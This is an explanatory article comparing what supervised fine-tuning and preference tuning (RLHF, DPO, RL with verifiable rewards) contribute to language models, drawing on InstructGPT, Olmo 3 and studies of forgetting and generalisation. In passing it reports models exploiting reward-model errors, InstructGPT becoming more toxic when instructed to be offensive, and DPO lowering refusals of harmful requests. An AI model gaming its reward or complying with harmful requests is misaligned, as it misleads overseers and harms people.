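# What supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each contribute to a language model's behaviour

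## What are the fine-tuning stages, and where did the usual division of labour come from?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a stretch of text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of general text. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. For some years, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by preference tuning. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers, token by token. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which answer is better. The best-known preference-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

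Teachers and practitioners often credit SFT with instruction-following and preference tuning with harmlessness and tone. Each of these is a stage attribution, a claim that one training stage caused a behaviour. The behaviour could always have another cause, such as the data that a laboratory happened to use in that stage, the objective (the formula whose value training raises or lowers), or an ability the base model had before fine-tuning.

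### One prompt through the stages

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, opens with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, replied with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of exercises do look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

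SFT begins with somebody writing a good answer to the prompt. Let x stand for the prompt, y for the answer, yₜ for its t-th token, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. Training lowers this quantity:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the written answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same loss, but the two differ in practice, according to *Instruction Fine-tuning*, Manning's summary of a chapter in its textbook on RLHF. In fine-tuning, developers wrap the conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. They also use much smaller batches than in pretraining. Around a million well-chosen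 prompts are typically enough, according to the same summary, with diminishing returns after that.

Preference tuning does not need a written answer. The model produces several answers to the moon prompt, and a labeller, a person paid to judge them, ranks them. Suppose the labeller prefers answer a to answer b. A reward model, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for a single number, gives the two answers the scores r(x, a) and r(x, b). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the judgement:

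P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A one-point lead for answer a means a 73% chance that the labeller picks it, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training makes the observed rankings as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise −log P over the ranked pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would fit the rankings equally well, so the reward model ranks answers without measuring their quality on an absolute scale.

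In the next step of RLHF the reward model stands in for the labeller. The moon prompt goes in alone, the language model answers it, the reward model scores the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training raises the average, over prompts and over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At β = 0.02, a 100-token answer loses one point of reward if each of its tokens has become about 1.65 times as likely as under the reference model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The usual algorithm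 is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the model. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated, whereas in SFT it learns from answers that someone else wrote.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Rearranging gives the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers share a prompt, that term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula then contains nothing except the two language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the result:

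DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) )

For the moon prompt, DPO needs one stored pair, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The loss falls when the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases, measured against the same ratio in the reference model. This can happen even when both answers become less probable.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The reward v(x, y) is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails, and v replaces r in the objective, with or without the KL penalty. A program has nothing to check in answers to the moon prompt as it stands, but if the prompt asked for exactly three sentences, a script could count them. Mathematics problems with known results and code with unit tests suit the method better.

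### InstructGPT and its results by stage

The sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. Researchers had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and then to fine-tune language models to summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's models, including story writing, brainstorming, questions, rewriting and chat.

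OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The SFT set had about 12,700 training prompts with written answers. For the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,200 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. PPO used about 31,100 prompts and no human labels. Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard language tasks, so the team mixed in further updates on pretraining text. They called that version PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it.

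Labellers preferred GPT-3 with a carefully designed prompt to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to both, and the PPO model to all three. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and to the largest SFT model about 73% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The other measures do not rise as steadily. The table's truthfulness and toxicity rows come from Ouyang and colleagues' automatic evaluations of their 175-billion-parameter models. The last two rows are labellers' judgements from OpenAI's post, which combines results across model sizes and omits plain PPO.

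| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true answers | 0.284 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
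| Invented content (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | – | 0.172 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 0.811 | 0.880 | – | 0.902 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but barely changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of the additional true answers must have been evasive or empty. PPO raised the share of true and informative answers to 0.752. This is the best result for preference tuning in the table, but it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the evaluators added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's share fell to 0.315, against 0.242 for GPT-3.

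Labellers checked for invented content in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases, the SFT model in 8% and InstructGPT in 17%. (Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT; the discrepancy is unexplained.) On either figure, the preference-tuned model invented content more often than the SFT model. Length may explain part of the gap, because the written answers to contractors' own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that imitates very short answers has less room to invent.

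The toxicity scores come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them already offensive. The model continues each opening, and an automatic classifier rates the continuation. The scores OpenAI published fall modestly, from 0.233 for GPT-3 to 0.199 for the SFT model and 0.196 for InstructGPT. These match the 175-billion-parameter results for prompts with an instruction to be respectful, although the post's caption describes its results as combined across model sizes. With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and with an instruction to be offensive it was far more toxic. Preference tuning seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be abusive. The SFT model scored lowest with no instruction, but Ouyang and colleagues warn that this may be because it produced very short or degenerate text.

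More generally, the table is hard to read from left to right as a sequence of stages. Its SFT model trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data), and the team chose the final version by its reward-model score, so human preference data had already influenced the "SFT" column. PPO started from a separate model, trained with two epochs of SFT and 10% pretraining text mixed in. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the SFT prompts, whereas customers supplied all the PPO prompts and the prompts on which labellers compared the finished models. Some of the apparent benefit of the preference objective could therefore come from training on requests like those in the evaluation.

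Data alone can substantially change the outcome of a stage. Ouyang and colleagues also used SFT to train GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, with about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to those of the SFT model trained on some 13,000 prompts only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's outputs only 27% of the time.

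### The division as it is taught

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) attributes format to SFT, style to preference tuning, and performance in checkable domains such as mathematics to RLVR. The summary of the first chapter by the publisher, Manning, gives SFT a slightly larger role, saying that instruction tuning teaches basic patterns of format and content, while RLHF shapes style and behaviour at the level of the whole answer. According to this summary, the underlying knowledge comes largely from pretraining.

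Liu and colleagues divide the work differently. They credit SFT with basic instruction-following and the desired style of response, including helpfulness, fluency and compliance with a format. They assign safety, politeness, harmlessness, tone and creativity to the preference stage, because it is hard to write down a single correct answer for such qualities but easy for people to say which of two answers they prefer. They therefore place style under SFT, whereas the other text places it under preference tuning, and it is hard to tell where "response style" ends and "tone" begins.

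Liu and colleagues' argument is about what annotators find easy. This is a sensible reason for a laboratory to collect comparisons, but it does not establish that SFT fails to teach harmlessness when somebody does write the demonstrations. Evidence that SFT can teach it predates the 2022 InstructGPT paper. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI used SFT on a small curated set of demonstrations, and OpenAI cites the work as having reduced harmful outputs.

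InstructGPT, the supposed source of the usual division of labour, supports it least on refusals. Its labellers prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and the team left refusals to later work. The finished model usually followed the user's instruction even when the result could do harm. OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem. The experiment did not test what preference tuning contributes to refusals, whatever its role in later models.

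OpenAI was also cautious about how much either stage had taught the model. In its post, it describes the whole procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. One reason it gives is that the procedure took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. This is consistent with the figures from Ouyang and colleagues, who report 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the largest SFT model and 60 for PPO-ptx, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. The small amount of computation only suggests that the stages taught little, since a short period of training can still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

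### What a current open pipeline contains

Not every model is now trained with SFT followed by RLHF. *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method it introduced under that name. DPO tuned the model on preferences without a separate reward model, and RLVR trained it on tasks whose results a program can check.

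*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along with the final versions. The base model is trained in three phases: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on mathematics, code and other selected material, and 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The pipeline splits after these three phases.

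| Branch | SFT data | DPO data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length before answering) | Examples with long reasoning traces | Contrastive pairs | Mathematics, code, instruction-following, general chat |
| Instruct (short, direct answers) | Includes examples written for function calling | Pairs with multi-turn conversations and controls on length | RLVR on core capabilities |
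| RL-Zero (for research) | None | None | Mathematics, code, precise instruction-following, or a general mix |

The two middle columns differ from what a reader of InstructGPT might expect. The DPO pairs follow delta learning, in which the chosen answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. No labeller has to compare the two, so "preference" is a somewhat loose name. For the Instruct branch, the developers also adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage brevity. If Olmo 3 Instruct turns out to be concise, the choice of pairs is at least as plausible a cause as the DPO formula. The label on the last stage is also loose, because Ettinger and colleagues include general chat in it, where a program often has no correct answer to check against.

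RL-Zero shows that a pipeline can skip SFT and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict Manning's summary, which calls SFT the essential foundation for RLHF because a model must keep to the question-and-answer format before anyone can collect preferences about its answers. RL-Zero uses a checking program, which needs no human preferences.

Post-training took about nine of the roughly 56 days needed to train the first 32-billion-parameter Think model on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The base model took the other 47 or so. The nine days covered SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, including repeated runs to find good settings.

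Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining of Olmo 3 Base, to prepare the model for later training. Comparing it with Olmo 3 Instruct to measure what fine-tuning added therefore means comparing two models that have both already trained on instructions.

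## Why would imitation and preference training teach different things?

SFT and preference tuning can be expected to produce different models even when they use the same prompts. SFT trains a model to give answers in the same proportions as its examples, whereas reward training shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. Preference data include bad answers as well as good ones. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the one SFT produced. These differences follow from the objectives, but much of this depends on the data more than the usual account suggests.

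### Covering the data or concentrating on the best answer

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions changes when they are swapped. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(data ‖ model), because its loss, the average of −log π over the example answers, equals this divergence plus a constant. Each term is weighted by the answer's probability in the data, so the divergence becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the data. RLHF minimises a reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), in which each term is weighted by the model's own probability. Omitting a good answer therefore adds little to the divergence, but producing an answer that the target makes very unlikely adds a lot.

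Suppose the target distribution gives 49% to each of two good answers and 2% to a bad one, and the model can only be even (a third on each answer) or peaked (96% on one good answer and 2% on each of the others). The forward KL is 0.32 for the even model and 1.24 for the peaked one, while the reverse KL is 0.68 for the even model and 0.58 for the peaked one. Minimising forward KL therefore favours the even model, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. This tendency is called mode covering. Minimising reverse KL favours the peaked model, which gives one of the good answers only 2% of the time, a tendency called mode seeking.

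The target in RLHF is the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the RLHF objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), so raising the objective means lowering the reverse KL to π*. The table applies the formula to three possible answers to the moon-landing prompt.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.5 | Result at β = 0.1 |
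|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple account | 0.30 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 | over 0.999 |
| Accurate but technical account | 0.50 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.182 | under 0.001 |
| Four more exercises | 0.20 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.010 | under 0.001 |

At β = 0.5, the three unscaled values are 0.30 × e⁴ = 16.38, 0.50 × e² = 3.69 and 0.20 × e⁰ = 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 20.27, gives the probabilities.

Suppose that writers produce demonstrations for this prompt, 60% of them simple accounts and 40% technical ones. Given enough capacity and training, SFT would bring the probabilities to 0.60, 0.40 and 0, whatever they were at the start. (The argument that maximum likelihood keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy rests on the same matching of proportions.) Reward training has no proportions to match, and without the KL penalty its optimum puts all the probability on the simple account.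 *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The direction of the KL matters if the model cannot fit the target or training stops early. Otherwise, a sufficiently flexible model would end up the same under both directions, because either divergence is zero only when the model equals its target. In the moon example, the whole difference comes from the targets, which are the writers' mixture of answers in one case and the reference model reweighted by reward in the other. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies reverse KL as the cause when reasoning models settle on a single solution, but adds that minimising the forward KL instead would need samples from the target, which are intractable to obtain.

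### Bad examples and the model's own answers

When SFT raises the probability of a demonstration, the combined probability of all other answers must fall, because probabilities sum to one. The demonstration doesn't indicate which of those answers should become less likely, but a preference pair does, by marking one answer as worse than another.

SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) also weight their updates differently. Both change the model along the gradient of log π(y | x), multiplied by a weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that in SFT this weight is always 1. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones get a weight of 1.73 each and the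 wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are correct, GRPO makes no update, whereas SFT would keep making its demonstration more likely.

GRPO therefore differs from SFT both in using negative weights and in training on the model's own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two while studying forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry ones. For RL, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. As the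 RL models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated language benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by noting that many distributions can solve a task perfectly, and RL finds one near the starting model. Suppose a checker accepts both accounts of the moon landing and rejects the list of exercises. Deleting the rejected answer and rescaling the others gives the simple account probability 0.375 and the other account 0.625, at a KL of 0.22 from the reference model. SFT on demonstrations of the simple account alone gives that account probability 1, at a KL of 1.20. Both models pass every time, but the SFT model's KL is more than five times as large. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a pass/fail reward converges on the nearest passing solution, under conditions that neural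 networks do not generally meet.

To test the explanation, they trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike, and 71% in the language models. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence forgot less than RL did, and SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL. The RL objective itself therefore did not protect old abilities better than SFT did when SFT had suitable data.

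On the chemistry task they then compared four objectives:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Good and bad answers** | GRPO | SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model |
| **Good answers only** | 1–0 Reinforce, which is SFT on the model's correct answers | SFT |

Both methods in the left column retained old abilities, while both in the right column forgot more. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Lai and colleagues that negative examples explain why RL causes less forgetting. But the result only covers forgetting on one task, and negative examples could still matter a great deal for teaching the new behaviour.

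Later work supports the finding that models forget less with RL, but it gives weaker support for KL as the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, and with SFT on answers produced by RL, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though it has only six results for each combination of model and task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives that a model forgets more when it learns from its own answers under a poorly matched teacher, but the derivation assumes the relationship between KL and forgetting.

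SFT covers only what is in its data, so it can forget more than RL. Lambert observes that the mode-covering argument might naively suggest the opposite, since SFT tries to cover everything. In the mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new examples alone ends with no probability on the old behaviour, and mixing in a 10% share of old examples preserves a 10% share of it. RL keeps the old behaviour in this model because its target explicitly includes it, so the contrast with SFT depends largely on that assumption.

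### The pull of the reference model

The closed-form solution also shows what preference tuning leaves alone. For any two answers a and b to the same prompt,

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = ( π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x) ) · exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β )

When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reward model scores two opinions or two openings equally, the balance between them should therefore carry over from SFT. This anchoring may also explain some findings about the values models express. SFT did not necessarily create the balance between two responses, though, since it may have left it unchanged from pretraining.

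Rare answers are hard to reach through RL, even when their reward is high. If the moon example had a fourth answer with a reward of 5 and a reference probability of one in a million, its final probability at β = 0.5 would be about 0.1%, and in practice RL might never sample it. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations could make the same answer common.

β sets how strongly the penalty anchors a model, and many developers now set it to zero when a program supplies the reward. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, DAPO and GLM-5 among the projects that dropped the penalty, and DeepSeek-R1 as one that kept it. He agrees with the usual rationale, that a correctness check is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Without the penalty, the model is still partly anchored, because it learns only from answers it is already likely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues' RL models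 stayed close to the starting model without any penalty. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty on the new task's prompts prevents forgetting only when those prompts are sufficiently similar to the old ones.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The best-known comparison of what the two methods teach is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Other tests kept the rules but changed the suits' colour or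 the city. The prompt always stated the rules.

| Test on unfamiliar conditions | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
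| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The rows with new directions give accuracy per step.) In the tests with new rules, most of the difference between SFT and RL comes from SFT's collapse, and RL's gains are modest. RL also used a checker that returned feedback and let the model try again. With one checking step, RL gained only 0.48 points on new card values, compared with 5.99 with ten.

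RL's success depended on the SFT that came before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every RL run failed because the base model's output was so rambling that the checker could not extract an answer to reward. RL also failed to restore performance on new rules after excessive SFT. One would expect both failures if RL mostly reweights answers that the model already gives.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When they changed the instructions in the prompt but scored answers by the old rules, success in most cases returned to roughly its level on the training task. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training. When they used random words for the four Sokoban moves during training, or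 varied the values of the face cards, models trained with ordinary SFT followed new instructions much better. SFT's failure on new rules therefore seems to have come largely from repetitive prompts.

For harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written reasoning, and the combination matched or beat RL. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks. This part of their result therefore shows that SFT can teach a model what another learned through RL, but it doesn't show that SFT can do without RL.

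Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also found a mismatch in the number of training answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per prompt did worse, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model. But RL had used eight answers per prompt. When SFT was given as many correct answers as RL had generated, about 39,000, it almost matched RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers brought SFT level with RL. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model, scored higher than RL.

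Surprisingly, imitating wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because many contained correct intermediate steps. RL's advantage here therefore did not depend on marking wrong answers as wrong. Some of the scores also look more like formatting failures than poor reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, far below guessing. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the problem to the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL in models that process images and text.

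### What a separate reward model adds

In all of these comparisons, RL learned from checks of whether an answer or action succeeded. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied human preferences instead in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They started from the fact that a reward model cannot contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that the language model's own answers add none. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if reward models and language models can represent the same reward functions, the language model can represent the optimum, and training finds it exactly.

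In practice the longer route worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text in two ways, offline and online, using DPO for both so that the optimiser could not explain any difference. The offline version learned from stored human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Both versions learned from rejected answers, so having negative examples cannot by itself explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of training examples in the online version barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make training easier.

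Swamy and colleagues think the advantage arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and RL then searches only among language models that it scores highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries about as well as one of equal size. If they are right, the gap should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Online training gained at most about one point with two-word summaries. It gained nothing when the reward counted overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge could not compute without knowing that summary. These were risky predictions and they held, but they were tested on only one family of models and one kind of task.

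Swamy and colleagues doubt that training on a model's own answers is valuable in itself, while Shenfeld and colleagues say it reduces forgetting. Both can be true, because training on these answers could keep the model near its starting point without adding information about preferences.

### Reinforcement learning as filtered imitation

Some researchers consider the whole opposition between SFT and RL misleading. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof, following Qin and Springenberg, that starts from a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the available answers come from π₀, the expected reward of a new model π is

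E_π[R] = E_π₀[ (π / π₀) · R ] ≥ E_π₀[ R · (1 + log(π / π₀)) ]

The inequality holds because u is never less than 1 + log u. On the right-hand side, only the average of log π over correct answers depends on π, and this average is the SFT objective on filtered data. SFT on correct answers therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when π equals π₀ and loosens as π moves away from π₀. For an answer that has become five times as likely, the true term is 5 and the bound gives 2.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes one correction, which weights each example by π / π₀.

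Lambert accepts that the SFT and RL updates share a core term, and describes SFT on curated answers as the special case in which every weight is positive. He still calls RL's negative weights a "huge difference", and thinks RL is how models learn harder problems and adapt to the software around them. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than an experimental result. He also says developers can make great models mostly with SFT.

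If RL is essentially filtered imitation, running SFT on the answers that RL generated should close the gap between the two methods. Some of the gap should remain if the negative weights do something that imitation cannot. The gap closed on forgetting, and on reasoning when there was enough data. Under the filtered-imitation view, a fixed set of correct answers should also become less useful as the model moves away from it, and repeated rounds of answering, filtering and imitating should resemble RL more closely. 1–0 Reinforce consists of such rounds, and it behaved much like GRPO on the chemistry task.

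When a model never succeeds at a task, neither GRPO nor imitation of its own successes gives it anything to learn from. Outside demonstrations still do, so SFT on them can teach the model something that RL cannot.

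## How can anyone tell which stage produced a behaviour?

To say that a training stage caused a behaviour is to say that the finished model would behave differently if the stage had not happened. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, turn this into a definition. Let Y(1) be the finished model's score on some test. Let Y(0) be the score it would have had if the developers had left out every update in that stage and carried out all the others as before. Then

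effect of the stage = Y(1) − Y(0)

Observing how a model would behave without a given training stage requires training a second model, which is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from the original training run. They approximate how the effect of each update in the stage carried through later updates, then add up the results. They tested the method on image classifiers and detectors of toxic text, which are very different from chat assistants. The approximation is also first-order, so it should be least reliable for stages that change a model a lot. Most researchers instead compare existing models or train small ones for the purpose.

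### The available comparisons

The easiest method is to compare checkpoints that a developer has released. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this with Tülu 3, tracking how quirks learned in SFT changed during DPO and RLVR. The researchers could not predict which quirks would become stronger and which weaker, but the quirks generally did not disappear. Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a behaviour appeared, but not why, because the data and the objective change together at each new stage. Stage names can also be misleading. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT started from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, so the step from the base model to "Instruct SFT" includes two rounds of SFT on different data.

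A laboratory can also stop its own pipeline after SFT and compare the result with the finished model, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. If the two models score similarly on a test, the later stages made little net difference to that score. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, or show whether preference tuning could have produced the same behaviour if SFT had not already done so.

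To separate the effects of the objective and the data, an experiment has to hold one fixed and change the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on the same survey opinions through SFT, DPO and GRPO. The training data were not quite identical, because SFT uses an answer, DPO uses a pair of answers and GRPO uses a reward. Every model also had to start with SFT to learn to reply with an option number, so none of the five training paths shows what DPO or GRPO does alone.

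The opposite design keeps the algorithms and changes the data. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct branches used the same three-stage recipe on different data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the two branches lost variety in their answers at different stages.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B model, continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens from a different source, and then put all six through identical SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copies trained on ordinary web text and on safety text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. DPO caused both drops, but their size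 depended on the pretraining data, whose effect had not shown up in the tests after SFT.

The same problem arises between SFT and RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models that scored higher after SFT could score well below their rivals after identical RL. A checkpoint's score therefore doesn't fully measure what SFT contributed to the finished model.

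Skipping a stage comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' definition. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and found that it often matched SFT followed by RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises such work and adds that RL after SFT tends to make a model's answers less varied, while RL alone can also raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Chu and colleagues' RL runs failed without SFT, but this may only mean that RL needed readable text from the model.

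Researchers can also reverse the order of the stages. In *SRFT* (2025), SFT after RL gave worse results on every benchmark than SFT before RL. *SRFT* attributes this to RL narrowing the spread of the model's output probabilities, which leaves the model less able to learn from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO in both orders and found that models exaggerated a majority opinion in the training data much less when GRPO came last. However, only the final stage used the lopsided data, so reversing the order also changed which method learned from it, and the result can't be attributed to order alone.

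The remaining design compares a model's internal representations before and after alignment. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) did this for several alignment methods on Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. Its tools included linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from the model's internal activity. The same training objective had inconsistent effects across model families. A further weakness of probes is that they may detect information that has no influence on the model's answers.

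### Preference tuning that arrives through SFT

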